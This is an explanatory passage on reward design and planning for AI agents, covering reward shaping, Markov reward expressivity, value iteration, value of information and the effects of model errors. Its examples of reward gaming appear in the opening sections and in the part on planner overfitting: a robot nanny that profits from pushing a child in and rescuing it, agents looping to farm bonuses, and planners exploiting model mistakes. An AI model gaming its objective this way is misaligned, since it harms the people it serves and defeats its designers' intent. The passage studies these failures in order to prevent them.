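Discounting doesn't solve this. An agent that discounts multiplies a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Designers use discounting partly because it keeps totals finite in tasks that never end. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the nanny's rescue comes one step after the push, together they earn −0.2 + 0.5γ, which is above zero whenever γ is above 0.4. A robot with a lower γ wouldn't push the child, but it would also turn down any job that gives a reward of −2 now and 5 on the next step.

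### Giving the history one score

One repair is to score the history as a whole. Yun and colleagues compare three formulas. One takes the average of the state scores. A "blame" formula ignores good states and adds up the scores of the bad ones, leaving out the state the robot started in, then divides by the number of bad states in the history. A variant of the blame formula counts a second visit to the same bad state half as much, a third visit a third as much, and so on. The histories below all start with a child who is already in the water:

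| What the robot does | Average | Blame | Blame, repeats count less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the child | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Rescues the child, pushes them in, rescues them again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Rescues the child, pushes them in, goes home | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

With the average, the robot gains nothing from the extra push and rescue. But it would still gain by pushing in a dry child and then rescuing them, since 0, −0.2 and 0.5 average 0.1, and leaving the child alone scores 0. Both blame formulas turn the push into a loss, but they add nothing for a rescue, so the robot helps only because going home scores worse.

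Yun and colleagues list nine properties that such a formula might have. No formula, including these three, can have all nine, because two of them conflict. One requires a history with a single state to score 0, and the other requires it to score whatever that state is worth.

### Paying for changes

A designer can also pay the robot for changes in the child's safety. Let Φ be 0.5 when the child is safe and −0.2 when the child is in the water, and let each step earn the new value of Φ minus the old one. A push then costs 0.7 and a rescue earns 0.7, so the two cancel out. A robot that comes across a child in the water still earns 0.7 for the rescue. Over a longer history, all the values in between cancel too:

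[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The total depends only on where the history starts and ends. The robot no longer gains from pushing children in, but the effort is its only reason not to, because the total leaves out the child's fright. A designer who cares about the fright needs to add a separate penalty for pushing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used differences of this kind in 1999 to help agents learn. An agent that earns a reward only at its goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. But an agent learning to ride a bicycle may go round in circles to keep collecting its bonus for progress. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem for a marathon runner who values every improvement on the previous day's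 time but doesn't mind getting slower. The runner's best strategy is to keep getting slower and then improving again.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. If the bonus for going from state *s* to state *s*′ is

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

then adding it to the task's own reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the function Φ, which is called the potential. It is also essentially the only kind of bonus on single steps that is safe in every environment. The reason is the cancellation again. The discounted bonuses along a history of *T* steps add up to γ^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). In an endless task, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as Φ stays within limits. In a task that ends, designers set Φ to zero in every final state. Either way, the bonuses add the same −Φ(*s*₀)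 to the value of every policy, so they can't change which one is best.

With discounting, the bonuses round a loop don't cancel exactly. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives their sum over a loop of *L* steps as (γ^*L* − 1)Φ(*s*₀). With γ = 0.9, the robot nanny gets −0.68 for the push and 0.65 for the rescue, or 0.585 after discounting, for a total of −0.095. It would get the same total for standing by for two steps while the child stays safe, so it gains nothing by going round the loop.

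Shaping can't repair a bad reward, because it preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designer started with. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains this for loops without discounting. Any change shaping makes to the total on the way out is cancelled on the way back, so the loop's total stays the same. If the designer added shaping to the nanny's original scores, each push and rescue would still earn 0.3, so the rewards for changes have to replace those scores.

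The theorem also doesn't cover what happens during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see only a small area around them to cross a grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. On the lava grids, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal, but one based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit. In 20 runs, they rewarded progress but did not penalise going back, and none of those agents learned the task. With such a bonus, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2 points after discounting, while reaching the goal earns at most 1, plus the bonuses collected on the way.

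Even a proper potential gave the agent a bonus for falling into the lava. Φ had to be zero in the final states and was negative everywhere else. Falling into the lava ended the attempt, so it counted as a final state, and a step into it from halfway to the goal earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forwards. Dying is never the best policy, because the agent loses the reward for reaching the goal, but the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

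### Four places to put the numbers

The nanny's designer has four basic options:

| Numbers attached to | Utility of a history | What the designer can express |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | *u*(*s*_T) | How things should end up, but nothing about how they got there |
| Each state | Sum of *u*(*s*) | How often or how long good and bad states occur, but not who caused them |
| Each step | Sum of *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | What the robot does and where, but not how this relates to earlier steps |
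| The whole history | U(*h*) | Any preferences over histories that meet the four standard axioms |

Step rewards are enough to stop the robot from pushing children in. If each push subtracts an extra 1 point, a push followed by a rescue loses 0.7 points overall, and rescuing a child who fell in by accident earns as much as before. Step rewards are less suitable if the child fell in because the robot left the garden gate open an hour earlier. The designer could subtract points for leaving the gate open, but the robot would then lose the same number of points whether or not anyone fell in.

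A function on whole histories can make that distinction. It can also fit any behaviour, which some critics consider a flaw, and it gives the agent no feedback until the history ends.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares utilities in *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) with rewards that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The two are equivalent if the agent knows how many steps it will take. A designer can add up the rewards to get a utility function, or turn a utility function into rewards by giving zero reward until the last step and then a reward equal to the whole utility.

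Rewards and utility functions are only partly equivalent for an agent that may run forever. Every discounted reward of limited size has a matching utility function, but some utility functions have no matching reward of this kind. Armstrong gives an example with two actions, where the utility is 1 if the agent always chooses the first and 0 if it ever chooses the second. An agent that switches to the second action after a million steps has a utility of 0, but its total reward would be almost the same as that of an agent that never switches, because discounting means that anything so late hardly affects the total. Armstrong advises using a utility function when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and rewards when the designer knows which moves are good but not where they should lead.

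### The reward hypothesis

Most learning agents use *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true.

The utility of a history can easily be written as a sum of rewards if rewards may depend on the past. The reward for each step can be the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate utilities cancel. But calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

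For Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences over histories need to meet five conditions: the four standard axioms and one called *temporal γ-indifference*. If and only if all five hold, there is a reward *r*(*t*) and a discount γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 for each kind of step *t*, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected value of

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

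where *h* is the rest of the history and an empty history has a utility of 0. The equation applies again to the first step of *h*, and so on to the end.

The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(*t*). Suppose a delivery is worth 50 and a breakage −100, and a step of waiting has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. Waiting first makes the delivery worth −1 + 45 = 44 and the breakage worth −1 − 90 = −91. The difference shrinks from 150 to 135, which is 0.9 times 150.

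Without discounting, the axiom requires the robot to be indifferent between two gambles. The first is an even chance of either waiting and then delivering the sample, or breaking it straight away. The second is an even chance of either waiting and then breaking the sample, or delivering it straight away. The chance of having to wait is the same in both, and the robot must not care whether the wait comes before delivery or breakage.

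The equation follows in a few lines. For any two histories A and B, the axiom amounts to

*u*(*t* followed by A) + γ(*t*)*u*(B) = *u*(*t* followed by B) + γ(*t*)*u*(A).

Collecting the terms for each history gives

*u*(*t* followed by A) − γ(*t*)*u*(A) = *u*(*t* followed by B) − γ(*t*)*u*(B).

The left side doesn't depend on B and the right side doesn't depend on A, so both must equal a number that depends only on *t*. That number is the reward *r*(*t*).

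Because the discount can vary from step to step, one theorem covers several common set-ups. If γ(*t*) is always 1, rewards add up. If it is always 0.9, the agent discounts in the ordinary way. If it is 0 at some step, nothing after that step counts, as when a delivery ends the trip. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing in 2019 that no single fixed discount can express every set of preferences we might consider rational.

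A designer has less freedom with these rewards than with ordinary utilities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to each one can change them, because longer histories collect it more often. In the grid with the two exits, for example, changing the reward for each step from negative to positive made the agent avoid both exits for ever.

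### A preference that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot nanny takes a child to the park or the library each morning and each afternoon. The parents want one trip to each place per day, in either order. The robot's state records only whether it is morning or afternoon.

There are four policies, which we can write as PL (park in the morning, library in the afternoon), LP, PP and LL. Only PL and LP are acceptable. Mornings and afternoons alternate whatever the robot does, so with a fixed discount factor, the value of a policy is a total for its mornings plus a total for its afternoons. PL and LP together contain a park morning, a library morning, a park afternoon and a library afternoon. So do PP and LL. Therefore

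V(PL) + V(LP) = V(PP) + V(LL).

If PL and LP were each better than both PP and LL, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can rank the policies as the parents do. For example, a reward of 1 for the park in the morning and 1 for the library in the afternoon gives PL 2 points a day, PP and LL 1 point each, and LP nothing. If the designer requires PL and LP to tie for best, PP and LL must tie with them.

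These preferences break the fifth axiom, under which adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse their order. After a morning in the park, the parents prefer the library to the park for the afternoon, but after a morning in the library, they prefer the park.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) introduced a two-state example with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also described an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down", and no Markov reward makes all four better than every policy that mixes directions.

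Another of their examples is less troubling. In it, the reward must distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this requirement because the two policies lead to the same histories, so a preference between them isn't about outcomes.

Some tasks can be expressed with a reward only if some acceptable policies may score higher than others. Suppose the parents object only to two trips to the library. No reward makes PP, PL and LP equally good and LL worse, since V(PL) + V(LP) would then be greater than V(PP) + V(LL). But a reward of 1 for each trip to the park gives PP 2 points, PL and LP 1 point each, and LL 0, so every acceptable policy scores higher than LL.

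A designer can check whether rewards can express a given task. Abel and colleagues first calculate how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality. The acceptable policies need to be compared only with those that differ from one of them by a single action. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none, in a reasonable time even for large problems.

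They ran this check on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results show that this limit isn't confined to a few contrived cases, but they don't show how often real designers run into it, because random sets aren't typical of what people want from robots.

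The reward that expresses a task can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will work may therefore be unable to write one reward that is right everywhere.

### Putting the past into the state

The parents can get what they want if the state also records where the child went in the morning. The two states become three: morning, afternoon after the park, and afternoon after the library. A reward of 1 for going somewhere different in the afternoon is now a Markov reward, because it depends only on the current state and action.

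The same change fixes the original nanny example. The designer can split "in the water" into "fell in" and "pushed in by the robot", and give 0.5 only for rescues of children who fell in. A push followed by a rescue then scores −0.2. Handling the open-gate case would also require a record of whether the robot had left the gate open.

Remembering history increases the number of states, as adding a battery level does. One extra state adds little work, but a robot that had to remember its last thirty outings would need more than a billion versions of each state, each with its own entry in the plan. A robot that learns by trial and error may also have to visit each version many times, unless it can apply what it learned in one version to the others.

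It often isn't necessary to remember everything. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest memory that is sufficient for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share an entry if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent finds them equally good whenever the same plan follows both.
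- They stay equivalent in this way after any further step that is the same for both.

The parents care about the order of outings only within a day, so the robot can forget yesterday's trips. But for some preferences, no two histories are equivalent, so the memory an agent needs grows with every step.

### Other languages for goals

A designer can also score each step with several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. In the nanny's case, one number could count trips to the park and another could count trips to the library, and a day would be acceptable only if both totals reached 1.

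Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can conflict with the standard axioms. Suppose a robot must do as much work as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Plan A is equally likely to produce 1 unit of work with a safety score of −1 or no work with a safety score of +1. Plan B always produces 1 unit of work with a safety score of −1. Only A meets the safety limit, so the robot prefers it.

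Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or does no work, which has a safety score of +1. Both plans are then allowed, because their expected safety scores rise to 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The expected amount of work is 0.25 units for A and 0.5 for B, so the robot prefers B. This breaks the independence axiom, which says that adding the same possibility to both plans should not change which one the robot prefers.

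Abel and Ho map these alternatives by asking two questions about each way of writing a goal. One is whether it can express anything that a Markov reward can't. The other is whether it works with dynamic programming, the family of planning methods that build a good plan from the values of later states. Their map includes:

| Goal language | What the agent aims for | Works with dynamic programming | More expressive than a Markov reward |
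|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Highest expected sum of step rewards | Yes | (baseline) |
| Average reward | Highest reward per step in the long run | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained | Highest reward with other totals kept within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic | One reward first, others only to break ties | No | Yes |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Unknown | Yes |
| First-order logic | A state that fits a description | Yes | No |
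| Temporal logic | Events in a certain order or at certain times | Yes | Yes |
| Reward programs | The highest score from a program that can examine the history | Varies | Yes |

Several of the more expressive languages still work with dynamic programming, so greater expressive power doesn't always make planning harder. The last column depends on what counts as a Markov reward. For example, average reward goes beyond an ordinary discounted sum, but Bowling and colleagues' theorem includes it as a case in which γ(*t*) is always 1.

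Temporal logic is expressive partly because its formulas can depend on what happened earlier. The parents could write their wish as "visit the park and the library before the end of the day", without listing any extra states. To plan for this, the robot still has to track which place the child has visited, but software can work out from the formula what the robot needs to remember.

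## Planning with a utility function and a transition model

With a utility function and a transition model, an agent can choose an action in four steps:

1. List the actions open to it in its present state.
2. Use the transition model to find the states each action could lead to, and their probabilities.
3. Score the results by taking the utility of where each history ends and subtracting the costs along the way.
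4. If an action leads to further choices, settle the last choice first and work backwards.

The first three steps are enough for a single choice, such as the delivery robot's choice of route. The fourth, backward induction, is needed because the value of reaching a state depends on what the agent will do there.

Working backwards also saves a lot of calculation. If an agent has two actions at every step and each has two possible results, a task of 20 steps has 4²⁰ histories, or about a trillion. But many of these pass through the same states. If the costs and the transition probabilities depend only on the latest step, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the planner can work out each state's value once and reuse it.

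### The Bellman equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman put this idea into an equation in the 1950s. With action costs, it reads

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [γV(*s*′) − *c*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)], summed over all next states *s*′.

- V(*s*) is the value of state *s*, meaning the expected utility of starting there and making the best choice at every step.
- "max over *a*" means that the agent takes whichever action *a* gives the highest total.
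- P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the transition model's probability of arriving in *s*′ after doing *a* in *s*.
- *c*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the cost of that step.
- γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later steps count in full.

In a final state there is nothing left to choose, so V(*s*) is simply the utility of ending there.

V appears on both sides of the equation. If the task has a fixed last step, V can be computed by working backwards from it, but there may be no last step if the agent can return to a state it has already visited. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that for γ below 1 the equation still has exactly one solution, which gives the best values any policy can achieve. The agent can then act well by looking one step ahead and taking the action that achieves the maximum in the equation.

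### Value iteration by hand

Value iteration solves the equation by repeatedly correcting a guess at each state's value. The planner puts its current guesses into the right-hand side and uses the results as its next guesses.

Suppose the delivery robot must get through two heavy swing doors, one from the dock to the hall and one from the hall to the laboratory. A hard push subtracts 2 from its utility and opens a door 80% of the time. A gentle push subtracts 1 and opens a door 50% of the time. If the door stays shut, the robot stays where it is. Reaching the laboratory adds 50, and there is no discounting.

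The laboratory's value is fixed at 50, and the guesses for the hall and the dock start at 0. In the first round, a hard push from the hall is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 − 2 = 38, and a gentle one is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 24, so the hall's new value is 38. From the dock, both pushes lead only to states with a value of 0. The gentle push is better because it subtracts 1 instead of 2, so the dock's new value is −1. In the second round, a hard push from the dock is worth 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × (−1) − 2 = 28.2, because the hall's value is now 38.

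| Round | Value of dock | Best push from dock | Value of hall | Best push from hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Gentle | 38 | Hard |
| 2 | 28.2 | Hard | 45.6 | Hard |
| 3 | 40.12 | Hard | 47.12 | Hard |
| 4 | 43.72 | Hard | 47.56 | Gentle |
| 5 | 44.79 | Hard | 47.78 | Gentle |
| 6 | 45.29 | Gentle | 47.89 | Gentle |
| In the limit | 46 | Gentle | 48 | Gentle |

If the robot has all the time it needs, gentle pushes are better than hard ones. A door takes two gentle pushes on average, at a total cost of 2, or 1.25 hard pushes, at a total cost of 2.5. Each door therefore takes 2 off the 50.

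The values after round *k* are the best the robot can expect if it is allowed only *k* pushes, so the earlier rounds give correct values for a robot with a limited number of pushes. In the hall, the robot should push hard when it has three pushes left, since it might run out of tries, but it can push gently when it has four or more.

Murphy shows that when γ is below 1, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds remove at least 90% of it. This guarantee doesn't cover the two-door example, where γ is 1. The values still converge there because every push has at least an even chance of opening a door, so the robot almost certainly arrives eventually.

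The right policy appears in round 6, when the dock's value is still 0.7 too low. Policy iteration, another standard method, takes advantage of this by improving the policy directly. Suppose the planner starts with the policy of always pushing hard. It first calculates that policy's values, which are 45 for the dock and 47.5 for the hall. It then finds that one gentle push followed by hard ones would be worth 45.25 from the dock and 47.75 from the hall, so it switches to gentle pushes in both places. The new policy's values are 46 and 48, and no further switch improves them, so the planner stops.

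### Looking before choosing a route

In the original problem, the delivery robot had a 5% risk of falling on the short route. Suppose this risk comes from water. The floor by the stairs is wet with probability 0.25, and the robot falls on 20% of trips when it is wet and never when it is dry. If the robot doesn't know whether the floor is wet, it still faces a 5% risk, so the short route is worth 40.5 and the long one 42.

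Now suppose the robot can look at the floor first, at a cost of 1. Backward induction begins with the choice it would face after looking:

| Floor | Short route | Long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (75%) | 48 | 42 | Short |
| Wet (25%) | 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × (−102) = 18 | 42 | Long |

The robot can therefore expect 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 42 = 46.5 after looking, or 45.5 after subtracting 1 for the look. This is more than the 42 it gets from the long route, so it should look first.

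The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing with the information, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it. Here it is 46.5 − 42 = 4.5. Looking reduces the robot's utility by 1, so the net gain is 3.5. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns and make the same choice it would have made without it.

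The value of looking depends on how uncertain the robot is. Let *w* be the probability that the floor is wet. If *w* is below 20%, the robot would take the short route without looking. Looking saves it 24 points on wet days, so looking is worth 24*w*. If *w* is above 20%, the robot would take the long route without looking. Looking gains it 6 points on dry days, so looking is worth 6(1 − *w*). Looking is worth the most, 4.8 points, when *w* is 20% and the robot is indifferent between the routes. If the robot loses 1 point by looking, looking is worthwhile when *w* is between about 4% and 83%.

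Course slides from the University of Washington apply the same calculation to an oil company. One of *n* blocks of seabed contains oil worth *C*, and each block costs *C*/*n*, so a company that buys at random breaks even on average. A seismologist offers a survey to find out whether block 3 has the oil. Suppose there are ten blocks at $1 million each and the oil is worth $10 million. If the survey finds oil, which has a 10% chance, the company buys block 3 and makes $9 million. If not, it buys one of the other nine and makes about $111,000 on average, because its odds have improved from one in ten to one in nine. The survey is therefore worth 0.1 × $9 million + 0.9 × $0.111 million = $1 million, which is the price of one block.

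A planner can value information this way only if it considers plans that branch. If it must fix every action in advance, "look, then take the short route" scores 39.5 and "look, then take the long route" scores 41. Both are worse than taking the long route without looking, so the planner would never look. In an example from Murphy, the best fixed sequence is worth 20, while a plan that depends on where the first step leads is worth 30. Many robots plan fixed sequences because this is faster, and recover some of the loss by replanning after every step.

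### Changing the goals or the model

The utilities and the transition model are separate, so a designer can replace either one and keep the other. Suppose the robot carries books instead of a sample. If it falls, somebody picks up the books and delivers them late, an outcome worth 30 before action costs. The transition model stays the same because the floor is as slippery as before. If the robot carries the sample but has new tyres that reduce its risk of falling on a wet floor from 20% to 5%, the designer changes the model and keeps the utilities.

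| | Short route | Long route | Look first | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 40.5 | 42 | 45.5 | Look first |
| Books instead of a sample | 47 | 42 | 46 | Short route |
| Better tyres | 46.1 | 42 | 45.5 | Short route |

With the books, the short route is better even when the floor is wet, by 44 to 42. Looking can't change the robot's choice, so it has no value. With the new tyres, the long route is still slightly better when the floor is wet, but the difference is too small to justify looking.

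A robot that had learned only a policy, such as "look, then avoid wet floors", would have no utilities or probabilities to edit, and might need retraining after either change. A planner only has to repeat its calculation. This advantage is greatest when experience is hard to get, because the robot can reuse what it has learned about floors and stairs for a job it has never done. The model must cover what the new job depends on, however. If it has no information about noise, for example, the robot can't use it to plan a quiet route past a lecture hall.

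### When the state is hidden

The robot learned the exact state of the floor by looking. Sensors are usually less reliable, and the agent then has to plan with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every observation.

Suppose the robot's camera reads "wet" on 80% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. If *b* is the robot's current probability that the floor is wet, the short route's expected utility is 48 − 30*b*, so the short route is better whenever *b* is below 20%.

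| Reading | How often | Chance that the floor is wet | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 72.5% | 6.9% | 45.9 | 42 |
| "Wet" | 27.5% | 72.7% | 26.2 | 42 |

The robot should trust the reading in both cases. It can then expect 0.725 × 45.93 + 0.275 × 42 = 44.85, so the camera's information is worth 2.85, compared with 4.5 for a perfect look. A second reading would not be worth another point, even if its errors were independent of the first reading's errors. After "wet", no second reading could bring the probability below 20%. After "dry", a second reading would gain the robot only about 0.77 on average.

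Planning with beliefs uses the same equation, with beliefs in place of states, but there are far more beliefs than states. The floor has two states, yet *b* can be any number from 0 to 1. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, and a belief consists of a probability for each one. Murphy calls finding the optimal policy "wildly intractable" in general. Practical systems use approximations, such as acting on the last few observations.

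A designer can also write the plan as a program that branches on sensor readings. In Poole's example, a robot has to get into a laboratory whose door is probably locked. The key is in one of two rooms, and the robot's key sensor makes mistakes. In one plan, the robot goes to the more likely room first. If the sensor detects the key, the robot picks it up and takes the safe way to the door. Otherwise, it tries the other room and then goes past the stairs, where it could fall. The plan can't branch on where the key really is, which the robot doesn't know. But the designer can calculate the plan's expected utility by averaging over every combination of key position, sensor error and fall. The robot doesn't need to calculate any probabilities while it carries out the plan.

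### When there are too many states

Value iteration updates every state in every round, which is impossible when there are as many states as in Go or on a busy street. If every action has a single known result, the planner has no probabilities to average over and only has to find the path with the lowest total cost, as a route finder does. It can avoid most of the work by searching outwards from the starting state and ignoring states that aren't on any good path.

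When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the planner can still consider only what might happen next. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations from the present state, favoring actions that have done well so far, and averages the results. The agent takes one action and then searches again. Patra and colleagues built a planner of this kind that simulates the same programs the robot uses to act. The robot can interrupt the planner at any time and take the best option found so far.

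AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, adds a neural network to this search. The network suggests promising moves, which reduces the number of branches, and estimates the value of a position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game, which give it a perfect transition model. Its successor, MuZero, learns its model from experience. The model predicts only the rewards, the values of future positions and the moves that a good search would choose, rather than everything MuZero will observe. This makes learning easier, but a model trained for one reward may leave out information needed for a different one, so some of the benefit of keeping goals and model separate is lost.

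Other systems learn a fuller model and train a policy inside it. Murphy describes DreamerV4, a 2025 system that learned to predict the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing it. The recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements but no rewards. The developers added reward functions afterwards and trained a policy on them entirely inside the learned model. Language models can also write the transition model as a computer program, which a planner can then run.

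### How errors in the model spread

A learned model is never exactly right. When the delivery robot put the risk of a fall at 2% instead of 5%, it overrated the short route by 4.5 points. Small errors can add up to large ones over many steps, because after a wrong prediction the rest of the imagined history continues from the wrong state.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on the total. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in any predicted transition, which we get by adding up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all the next states. For a risk of 2% instead of 5%, ε_T is 0.06, since the probability of a fall is 0.03 too low and the probability of no fall is 0.03 too high. Then, for any policy, the value predicted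 by the model differs from the true value by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, so the second term grows with the square of this number. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the formula overstates the damage, because it allows the model to misplace the same probability again and again until the total exceeds 100%. They prove that the largest possible error is

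1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table shows both limits for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts one percentage point of probability in the wrong place at each step, so that ε_T is 0.02:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

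As an example of the worst case, suppose a machine earns 1 on every step forever, but the model includes a 1% chance that it breaks down for good on each step. With γ = 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50. An agent that cares about only ten steps or so can tolerate the same model error that would badly mislead a more patient agent.

An agent that plans with the wrong model can lose up to twice the error in its value estimates, because the estimate may be too high for the plan it chooses and too low for the best one. With γ = 0.9, misplacing one percentage point of probability could therefore reduce the value the agent obtains by up to 1.65.

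By comparison, an error of 0.01 in every predicted reward changes the value by at most 1 when γ is 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. That conclusion applies to small errors of equal size, not to a utility function that leaves out an entire cost.

### Why planners find their models' mistakes

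The lemma limits the error for any one policy, but a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted value. That value may be high because the policy is good or because the prediction is too high.

Suppose the robot has ten routes, each really worth 42. The model overrates or underrates each one by 3, with equal chances, so its estimates are right on average. But the robot takes a route with the highest estimate, which is 45 unless the model underrates all ten, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The robot therefore almost always expects 45 and gets 42. If there were also a route worth 44 that the model scored correctly, the robot would almost always pass it over. With only one misjudged route, it would do so half the time, so considering more options makes the problem worse.

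*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this "planner overfitting" and reduces it by restricting the plans the planner may consider. The same thing happens when a planner uses a learned reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that searching harder usually lowered the true reward in simulated robot tasks.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when a model reverses the true order of two policies. The delivery robot's 2% estimate does this by ranking the short route above the long one. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. If policies may change over time in any way, a model must either rank every policy correctly, rate them all equal, or reverse at least one pair. The proof doesn't show that the planner will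 choose from a reversed pair, or that it would lose much by doing so. For agents that discount, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

Measured overestimates of a plan's reward can be modest. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward predicted for each plan with the reward the agent received. With a planning horizon of 10 steps, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19, depending on the search method, and with 30 steps by 2.41 to 2.56. This is weak evidence that the search itself was finding errors, because the gap was nearly the same for all the search methods and part of it came from a value estimate designed to be optimistic.

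One remedy is to keep the planner close to the model's training data, for example by lowering a plan's score when several models predict different outcomes for it. But a planner that always stays close to the data can hardly do better than the behaviour recorded there. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. Records of good driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them is least reliable about the actions that matter most for safety, and researchers can't deliberately crash cars on public roads to collect the missing data.

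One self-driving system learns from failures staged in a simulator with poorly trained drivers and scripted disturbances. An expert driving program labels every moment with what the car should have done and how good its situation was. The system uses this data to learn a transition model and a separate collision predictor, which is trained so that harder braking never raises the predicted risk. While driving, the planner uses the transition model to predict the results of many short sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward minus a penalty for collision risk, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

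In the driving simulator CARLA, SAFER completed 95% of its routes on average, the most of any method compared. In MetaDrive, another simulator, it earned the highest total reward in both regular traffic (53.4) and dangerous traffic (49.0). The CARLA tests gave the planner a bird's-eye view taken directly from the simulator, so they don't measure how well it would drive using cameras. Because the collision penalty is limited, enough predicted progress can still outweigh it.

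### The transition model inside a capable agent

Training an agent to choose actions without an explicit model, which some researchers have hoped would avoid these difficulties, doesn't remove the need to learn how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out the transition probabilities from them.

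Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and makes no random choices.
- Someone can give it any goal made up of a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

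The agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the estimate recovered from the agent's policy is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

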